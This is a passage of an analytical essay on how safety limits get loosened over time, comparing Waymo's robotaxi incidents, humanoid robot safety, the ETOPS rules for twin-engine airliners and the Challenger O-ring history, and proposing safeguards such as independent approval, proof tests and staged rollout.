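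NASA made a similar choice in August 1985, when it kept flying while it looked for a fix for the O-ring problem. The lack of collisions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because by the rule of three, a school year with none is consistent with an average of up to three a year. But if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, a morning shutdown would have moved some passengers into more dangerous cars, which is a substantial point in Waymo's favour. Settling the question would require comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass a school bus, per bus encountered. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement from Peña that the cars met thousands of school buses a week, but that figure covers the whole country and can't be compared with Austin's count.

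### Freeways opened, closed, reopened and closed again

Waymo did not carry paying passengers on freeways until November 2025, when it began doing so in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. At the launch, the company promised a strong focus on safety and reliability. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that Waymo also pointed to the millions of miles its cars had driven on city streets. Those miles were relevant to how well the cars recognized other vehicles, but less relevant to conditions found only on freeways. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, warned that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can also differ there.

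Waymo's cars had trouble with construction and police activity. In April and May 2026, cars in Arizona and California failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

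On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective work. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports the company's response that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

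Waymo had resumed freeway service because it believed it had fixed the fault. NASA's engineers had believed the same after two flights in late 1984 returned with undamaged O-rings. But a few months without an incursion would be good evidence of a repair only if the cars had met many closures in that time and handled them correctly. Waymo may know how many they handled. Resuming service was a reasonable decision that turned out badly if the cars had passed 1,000 closures without trouble before November, but it was premature if they had passed only 20.

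Within a year, Waymo relaxed this limit, restored it, relaxed it again and restored it again, the last time after the state intervened, so the overall pattern is not a steady loosening. Other limits did become looser during the same year. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that on 21 November 2025 the DMV enlarged the area of California where Waymo could operate. In August 2026, a month after the cars had returned to freeways, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a passenger safety plan covering a larger area and a new model of vehicle.

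### What Waymo's crash rates can show

In December 2025 Waymo reported 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but an outside analysis also found signs of improvement. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found in federal data that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the number per million miles was falling.

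If assertive driving had made the cars much more dangerous in ordinary traffic, these figures should have got worse. They have improved, which is evidence against large, widespread harm. The improvement is weaker evidence about any recent change, because the figures cover every mile since the service began and so respond slowly. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles under cautious settings and then 10 million under looser ones that double its crash rate. The rate for all 110 million miles rises by only 9 percent, which an improvement elsewhere could easily hide.

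A comparison with human drivers also doesn't show whether a company has loosened its limits. A fleet could have a tenth of the human crash rate and still be twice as dangerous as it was the year before. Both comparisons came up after 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That is a good result for the braking system, but NHTSA is also asking how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether 17 mph was too fast to begin with.

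A low crash rate also doesn't prove much about rare situations. Nearly all of the two million miles the fleet drives each week involve neither a stopped school bus nor a closed freeway lane, so the cars could handle both badly without much effect on the overall crash rate.

### Humanoid robots

Makers of general-purpose robots have left much less evidence. The most direct public claim that one of them weakened its safety precautions comes from Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the California humanoid maker Figure AI, who sued the company in federal court in November 2025. According to CNBC's report on the case, Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He says that in the same month it closed its funding round, Figure gutted a safety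 plan he had presented to prospective investors. He also says the company dismissed him in September, days after his most thoroughly documented complaints. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

These are one side's claims in a dispute over a dismissal. If they are all true, Figure abandoned a safety plan soon after it had served a purpose with investors, over the objections of the person responsible for safety. That would be closer to Barkett and colleagues' "amoral calculator" than to normalization of deviance. The claims also concern a plan rather than an operating limit, and there is no allegation that Figure relaxed speed or force settings step by step as its robots worked without incident.

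A larger change is under way as humanoids move out of fenced areas. Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot that carries containers in warehouses, has worked in areas closed to people, and the company has been developing a version to work alongside them. A fence protects people however badly the robot behaves. Without one, they depend on its sensors, its filter and its ability to stop without falling over. Removing the fence need not make the work more dangerous if these protections are good enough, but years of safe work behind a fence can't show that they are. The robot met no people there, so its filter never had to prevent it from hurting anyone.

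No maker of general-purpose robots appears to publish a dated record of its safety-filter settings, with the reason for each change and the number of interventions before and after it. Incidents mostly reach the public as video clips. A clip may show a humanoid thrashing about or falling, but viewers can't tell from it what the robot's force limit was that day or whether the limit had been lower a month earlier. The lack of published records is consistent with companies having repeatedly loosened their limits, tightened them or left them unchanged.

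### How well the cases fit

The table compares the cases by the features that would distinguish normalization of deviance from a single poor decision.

| Change | Departure from an earlier limit? | Known steps | Quiet record given as a reason? | Tightened later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's braking delay and disabled Volvo system | None on record | One design | Not reported | Yes, after a death |
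| Uber's cut from two operators to one | Yes | One | No; easier logging and more test cars | Yes, after a death |
| Tesla's rolling stops | Yes, from the law | One | Not reported | Yes, with no known crash |
| Waymo's assertive driving | Yes, by its own account | Unknown | Mainly the need to expand | Not known |
| Waymo's freeway service | Yes | Opened, then reopened | Partly; also a software fix | Yes, twice |
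| Waymo's service area | Yes | Several | Its general safety record | Not overall |

None of these cases clearly repeats the O-ring history. Uber and Tesla made decisions that were later reversed, either by a regulator or after an accident, but neither company is known to have kept loosening the same limit because nothing had gone wrong. Waymo's driving style might have changed in that way, but only the company's internal records could show whether it did.

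Waymo's service area is the best example of a limit that moved in many small steps without ending in disaster. The company began driverless rides for the public in Phoenix in 2020. In the Bay Area, it expanded south from San Francisco starting in August 2024, reached Mountain View in June 2025 and began serving San Jose that November. Sacramento and San Diego followed in 2026. Each new area exposed the cars to unfamiliar streets and weather, and Waymo could draw on the uneventful record of the previous expansion each time. From the outside, this looks much like the early stages of drift, and an investigator could easily describe it that way after a serious crash in Sacramento.

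The difference may be that Waymo can learn more from each step than NASA could. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before it lost Challenger, whereas Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week, so an ordinary fault in a new city should cause minor crashes within weeks, before it kills anyone. Faults that appear only in rare conditions are harder to catch this way. Waymo's safe miles on dry roads had not prepared its cars for flooded streets, and in May 2026 it had to suspend service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of storms and cars that drove into them, as SFist (2026) reports.

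Waymo has also tightened limits after evidence of problems emerged, which counts against a simple story of drift. But people outside the company did a lot to expose those problems. Austin's buses carried cameras, passengers described being driven through construction zones, and a video of the car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol spread widely before the freeway ban became public. Inside a warehouse, a robot arm that passes 10 centimetres closer to a technician than it did last year would probably go unnoticed unless the company was measuring the distance.

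## When is loosening a limit justified, and what would catch it when it is not?

A robot's first limits are guesses, because engineers have to set them before it has worked anywhere, when they don't yet know how people will move around it or how well its sensors will cope with dust and glare. Some will turn out stricter than necessary, and loosening those can be justified because needless caution can also do harm. If a warehouse robot stops so often that staff go back to lifting the boxes themselves, they face less risk from the robot but are more likely to hurt their backs.

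A strict limit can also draw attention away from dangers it doesn't cover. For decades, American rules kept twin-engine airliners close to airports but were much looser for airliners with three or four engines. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes a Boeing study of a modern four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight. If the cabin lost pressure during roughly the middle five hours, the crew would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where the aircraft would burn too much fuel to reach either end of its route. The extra engines would not help. The FAA began to require enough fuel for such an emergency when it rewrote the rules that had let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from airports.

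Those rules, known as ETOPS (originally short for extended-range operations with twin-engine aircraft), are a well-documented case of a regulator loosening a safety limit in steps over decades, with good results so far.

### How twin-engine airliners came to cross oceans

In 1936, an American airline flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show that its route had a landing field at least every 100 miles. From 1953, aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). Three-engine aircraft became exempt in 1964. Today the 60 minutes are measured at the aircraft's speed with one engine stopped.

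Piston engines were unreliable enough to justify the rule. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, reports that in 1952 they failed about once every 4,000 hours. Suppose each engine fails r times per hour and the aircraft is always T hours from an airport. Either engine can fail first, and the other must then fail within T hours, so a twin-engine aircraft loses both about

2r²T

times per flight hour. With r at 1/4,000 and T at one hour, that is once in 8 million flight hours. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect it to happen every 16 years.

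The risk depends on the square of the engine failure rate, so halving that rate allows the aircraft to fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk. Jet engines were far more reliable than piston engines, and in 1977 the FAA let twin-engine aircraft fly 75 minutes from an airport over the Caribbean. It published criteria for 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The first passenger flight under the ETOPS rules, a TWA Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris in February 1985, went no farther than 75 minutes from an airport and saved 76 nautical miles. Eleven FAA representatives on board watched the engine readings.

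The table applies the formula to successive limits. The piston-engine rate is the 1952 average, and the others are the highest rates the FAA normally accepts under its certification rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*.

| Longest diversion | Engine failures or shutdowns per 1,000 hours | Average flight hours before losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (piston engines) | 0.25 | 8 million |
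| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | About 420 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | About 910 million |

On these assumptions, each step allowed longer diversions and still left passengers safer than before. Keeping the old 60-minute limit would have been safer still, since an aircraft with the best engines in the table would then lose both only once in 5 billion hours. The airlines used part of the improvement in engines to fly shorter routes and kept the rest as extra safety.

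A combination of aircraft and engine normally has to run for 250,000 engine-hours across the world's fleet to qualify by experience. At the highest shutdown rate allowed for 180-minute approval, that would produce about five shutdowns, enough for a rough measurement. The loss of both engines is too rare to measure this way, so the FAA based its limits on shutdowns of individual engines, a precursor that happens often enough to count.

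The manufacturer also has to list every unplanned shutdown and loss of thrust, and generally has to correct the cause of each. An airline needs a year's experience with the combination before it can fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 before it moves to 180, although the FAA can shorten both periods. Mechanics check critical systems and oil consumption shortly before each flight. The rules also restrict the same maintenance on both engines during one visit, because a single mistake could disable both.

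### How well has it worked?

Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best the industry could achieve, but the rate later fell to 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and the aggressive maintenance that manufacturers introduced to stay within the limits. In March 2003, the crew of a United Airlines Boeing 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific, flew for 177 minutes on the other and landed safely in Hawaii.

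DeSantis writes that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address, but this depends on which dangers count. In 2008, ice in the fuel system cut the power of both engines on a British Airways 777, which crashed just short of a London runway. He excludes this crash because the plane was landing. The formula assumes that engines fail independently, so it does not account for a shared cause like this one.

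Some people objected to the whole approach. *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990) quotes Robert Besco's view that the failure of a single system should not force an aircraft to operate under emergency conditions. A low shutdown rate makes the emergency rarer, but it doesn't fully answer his objection, because a twin that loses one engine has no spare, while a four-engine aircraft still has three engines.

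Boeing later wanted the 777 approved for 180 minutes on first delivery, before the aircraft had any service record. European regulators refused and held their airlines to 120 minutes for a year, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. The FAA had agreed to accept design analysis and testing in place of a service record. Its current version of this method requires the manufacturer to show that it has removed the faults that affected its earlier aircraft, and to fly the longest permitted diversions with an engine shut down. In at least two of these diversions, the same remaining engine must run at the highest thrust it can sustain.

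In 2018 the FAA had to reverse part of the loosening. Rolls-Royce had found that some compressor blades in its Trent 1000 engines vibrated at high thrust under certain conditions and could crack. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that a pilot who loses one engine increases the thrust of the other, possibly for hours. The first failure would therefore make the second more likely. The FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140, as AINonline (2018) reports, and prohibited extended flights with certain versions of the engine. The order took effect the day it was published, without the usual comment period, although no aircraft had been lost.

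Regulators also learned from near misses. In 1983 and 2001, foreign twin-engine airliners ran out of fuel and glided to a landing. The FAA called the safe landings "extremely lucky" and began requiring a warning that sounds while there is still enough fuel to divert. But it exempted existing designs with approvals of up to 180 minutes, which made the rule narrower than the FAA's reasoning suggested it should be.

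### Five questions to ask before loosening a limit

In both the ETOPS approvals and the O-ring waivers, qualified people reviewed a departure from an earlier rule, cited good results so far and signed their names. The table compares the two on five questions that could also apply to a robot's limits.

| Question | ETOPS | O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| Do engineers understand how the failure happens? | They traced and corrected the causes of most shutdowns | Their erosion limit did not apply to a ring that failed to seal |
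| Has anyone deliberately used the margin? | Test crews flew long diversions on one engine | Only in part; rings with cuts in them sealed in the laboratory |
| Does the evidence come from similar conditions? | Each approval covers one combination of aircraft and engine | Managers applied launches at 53°F and above to one at 31°F |
| Who has to prove the case? | The manufacturer and the airline | On the last evening, the engineers who wanted to wait |
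| Can someone restore the old limit? | The FAA did so in 2018 | NASA could delay a launch, but waived its constraint each time |

These questions come from two cases whose outcomes are known, and hindsight can make one look careful and the other careless. Even ETOPS doesn't fully satisfy them. For example, a manufacturer need not correct a shutdown if it can't determine the cause. The questions are better used to decide how much to loosen a limit, and on what conditions, than as a pass-or-fail test.

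Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to start braking 40 centimetres from a person instead of 50. She can measure the arm's stopping distance at different speeds and loads. She can also test whether it stops in time when a dummy leans towards it, using the lighting and clothing found at the site. She should have to show that 40 is enough; a colleague who objects should not have to prove that somebody will get hurt. She should also ask what else will change once the limit has moved. If the site moves its workbenches 10 centimetres closer to the arm, restoring the old limit would make the arm keep stopping throughout the day.

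A planner that issues fewer dangerous commands is like a more reliable engine, and a company might reasonably loosen a limit if doing so gives up only part of the added safety. But the FAA approved each engine separately and kept measuring the shutdown rate after each approval. A company following this example would allow the looser limit only for a particular version of the planner and measure how often that version issued dangerous commands. When it installed a new version, it would restore the old limit until it had tested that version.

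### Comparing with the original limit

If engineers shorten the arm's 50-centimetre limit by 10 percent five times, the limit ends up at 29.5 centimetres, and the arm needs 30 to stop. Each change may sound modest compared with the previous setting, but together they shorten the limit by 41 percent. A reviewer who compared every proposal with the original 50 centimetres would see that the fifth change left no margin.

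ETOPS contains a mild version of this problem. In 1985 the FAA allowed airlines to exceed the 120-minute limit by up to 15 percent, to 138 minutes. It withdrew the allowance in 1988 and restored it in 1994. In 2000 it allowed a similar 15 percent extension of the 180-minute limit, to 207 minutes, but only over the North Pacific and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal route. These restrictions helped keep the FAA from routinely setting each new limit as a percentage above the last.

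A company would also need a log of every change, including those that don't affect the stopping distance, such as a longer delay before a detection counts. For each change, the log should record the original value, the reason, the evidence and who approved it. Somebody then has to read the entries together. NASA had recorded O-ring damage but never analysed the trend, according to *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Only one field joint had shown damage in the first nine flights, while more than half of the later missions had erosion or escaping gas at such a joint. Wiley Bunn, who was in charge of reliability and quality at the Marshall center, said the trend was obvious once someone assembled the figures properly.

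A log can also become inaccurate. Contractors at Marshall still listed the field joint as having a backup seal on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the Challenger accident. In a robot company, engineers may start a new log with each model and enter the current limit as the original. A new design can justify a new baseline, but only if somebody recalculates its limits from its stopping distance and sensors. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and asking for fresh safety evidence for every new generation of AI system.

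### Approval from outside the production line

The engineer who wants a robot to work faster may be the person best able to judge whether its limit is too strict, but she also benefits from deciding that it is. Independent approval gives the decision to someone who isn't responsible for output or deadlines.

NASA had a safety staff, but the Commission heard hours of testimony before realizing that no witness had mentioned it. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call on the night before Challenger's launch. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

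Safety staff also helped weaken the system. Until 1983, Marshall had to report all problems and trends in flight-critical hardware to the shuttle program's managers in Houston. NASA then narrowed the requirement mainly to hardware shared between projects, so Marshall no longer had to report a problem just because it affected flight safety. The safety director at the Johnson center in Houston, who had submitted the change, later said he was trying to streamline a system that was unproductive now that the shuttle was operational. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent its monthly reports of open problems to a long list of recipients, but not to the program's management.

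After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent technical authority for NASA. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, have sole power to grant waivers, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Direct funding was important because the board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for resources, even though NASA had reorganized its safety work after Challenger.

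An authority of this kind could refuse the engineer's request even if every production manager supported it. Barkett and colleagues would also require a written answer to each safety objection and a way to take the objection to people outside the management chain that wants to proceed. They suggest asking teams, before a release, to imagine a failure and describe the decisions that could have led to it.

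None of this guarantees a better decision. An approver who sees only a summary written by the production team may sign off without checking the decision, much as NASA's senior reviewers did when they received a one-page chart. If approval for a shorter distance takes months, engineers may reduce the intrusion allowance instead because nobody thinks to ask about it. The evidence for independent approval comes largely from accident reports, which leave out organizations that operated safely without it.

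### Sending dangerous commands on purpose

In the imaginary fleet of 10,000 robots, a real demand on a safety filter occurs about every ten days. Instead of waiting for one, engineers can clear the area, put a dummy in the arm's path and command the arm to move into it. If the filter works, the arm stops and they record how far from the dummy it stopped. Safety engineers call a scheduled check of this kind a proof test.

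A proof test is most useful for faults that have no effect until the filter has to act, such as a broken connection to the brakes. If such faults develop at a steady rate λ and engineers test at intervals of T, each fault stays hidden for half an interval on average, so the filter is out of action about λT/2 of the time. With one fault per robot every 50 years and a test every year, there is a 1 percent chance that the filter is broken if it is needed at a random time. Testing every month reduces that to less than 0.1 percent. The formula assumes the test reveals every such fault and technicians repair it at once.

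If each of the 10,000 robots ran one test a month, the fleet would complete more than 300 a day, whereas 300 natural demands would take over eight years. But 300 passes in the same test are little evidence of safety in situations the test leaves out. A test with a stationary dummy in good light will catch a dead brake, but not that 40 centimetres is too short when a person leans forward in glare. After loosening a limit, engineers would have to test the conditions that the lost margin used to cover.

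Testing can damage the thing it is meant to check. Before a test firing in Utah in May 1985, for example, the leak check on a booster joint pushed grease from an O-ring through the protective putty to the inside of the motor. Repeated emergency stops could also wear out a robot's brakes. Tests can also become too easy. If engineers adjust or train a filter on the same few tests every month, it may learn to handle those tests and little else. The results will then improve without any improvement in protection.

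Proof tests can cover people as well as machines. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners who almost never see a real weapon stay in practice and supervisors can count how many false ones they miss. A robot company could add staged near misses to the records that its safety reviewers examine, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among ordinary requests in its experiment. Without planted cases, the company could not reliably tell how many real near misses its reviewers overlook.

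### Counting near misses across the fleet

A single site has too few close approaches to judge a limit by. The FAA deals with a similar problem by counting engine shutdowns across the world fleet, including aircraft that never fly extended routes. In the FAA's example, an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft flies about 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown puts its rate at 0.014 per 1,000 hours, above the limit of 0.01, and keeps it there for 12 months. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. When one airline's rate is high, the FAA therefore investigates whether the shutdowns have a common cause and whether the airline has corrected it, rather than withdrawing an approval on the rate alone.

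Robot makers could pool records of the distance left when their arms stop, along with any reports from people nearby. They would have to decide what counts as a near miss before they saw the results. In many of their comments on the proposal for the FAA's 2007 rule, manufacturers and airlines asked the agency to count fewer events as shutdowns or to soften the consequences of a high rate. Some of these requests may have been fair, since the airlines worried about losing their approval through bad luck. But a company can improve its near-miss rate by redefining a near miss, and if it does so after every bad month, the rate will become meaningless.

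### Staged release and automatic return

A company can limit the harm from a bad decision by loosening the limit on some of its robots first. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example tries the new setting on 1,000 of the 10,000 robots. Together, those robots would make about three stops with less than 15 centimetres to spare in 30 days under the original limit, and about 30 under the loosened one. She could program the old limit to return automatically after the eighth such stop.

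If the change had no effect on close stops, the chance of reaching eight close stops in 30 days by luck would be only about 1 percent. If it made them ten times as common, the eighth would come after about eight days, and the chance of an injury in that time would be less than 1 percent. The engineer would not have to convince anyone to stop the trial, because that decision would have been made before there were any results.

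The new limit could also expire after the trial unless someone presented evidence for keeping it, so the burden of proof would stay on those who want the looser limit. However, a temporary permission can become permanent through repeated renewals, as NASA's waivers of the launch constraint did in practice. A company could also weaken an automatic return to the old limit by raising the trigger from eight stops to 12 after an inconvenient trial, or by choosing trial sites where few people walk near the robots. The trigger therefore needs the same protection as the limit.

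### What the rules require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, relies on a risk assessment of the installed robot cell. Changing a limit can invalidate that assessment, which is why the companies that worked with Bajrami and colleagues were reluctant to change their limits. A formula in the standard, such as the one for separation distance, gives the assessor a fixed baseline that doesn't depend on last year's setting. But the standard leaves some values to judgment, such as the intrusion allowance, and an assessor could still start from the previous file and approve a slightly lower one.

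Robots that have to balance don't yet have their own safety standard. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, note that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands stably by itself. The humanoids in their database weigh 66 kilograms on average and can fall on someone. ISO began work on a standard for industrial robots that balance, ISO 25785-1, in July 2025. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) gives a three-year timetable, so the standard would be published in about mid-2028. Novanta, a technology company that takes part in the drafting, says the aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This would suit machines that change quickly, but manufacturers would have to work out many of the limits themselves.

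The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, includes digital changes in its definition of a "substantial modification" to a machine, so a software update to a safety limit can qualify. It qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the machine, or for the part affected, and must assess its conformity again.

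If a warehouse shortens a robot's stopping distance within the range its manufacturer allows, the change would probably fall outside this definition, and so would an update the manufacturer planned from the start. Going beyond that range would come closer to qualifying, but an increase in risk would not be enough by itself. If a reviewer decided that the site needed no new guard, the change might not count as substantial even though it had reduced the safety margin.

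Other parts of the regulation still apply to changes that fall outside the definition. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. The manufacturer must also provide for a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine is sold, covering five years from each upload. Inspectors could use this log to find out when a limit changed, but they would need the company's own records to learn why it changed and how far it had moved from the original.
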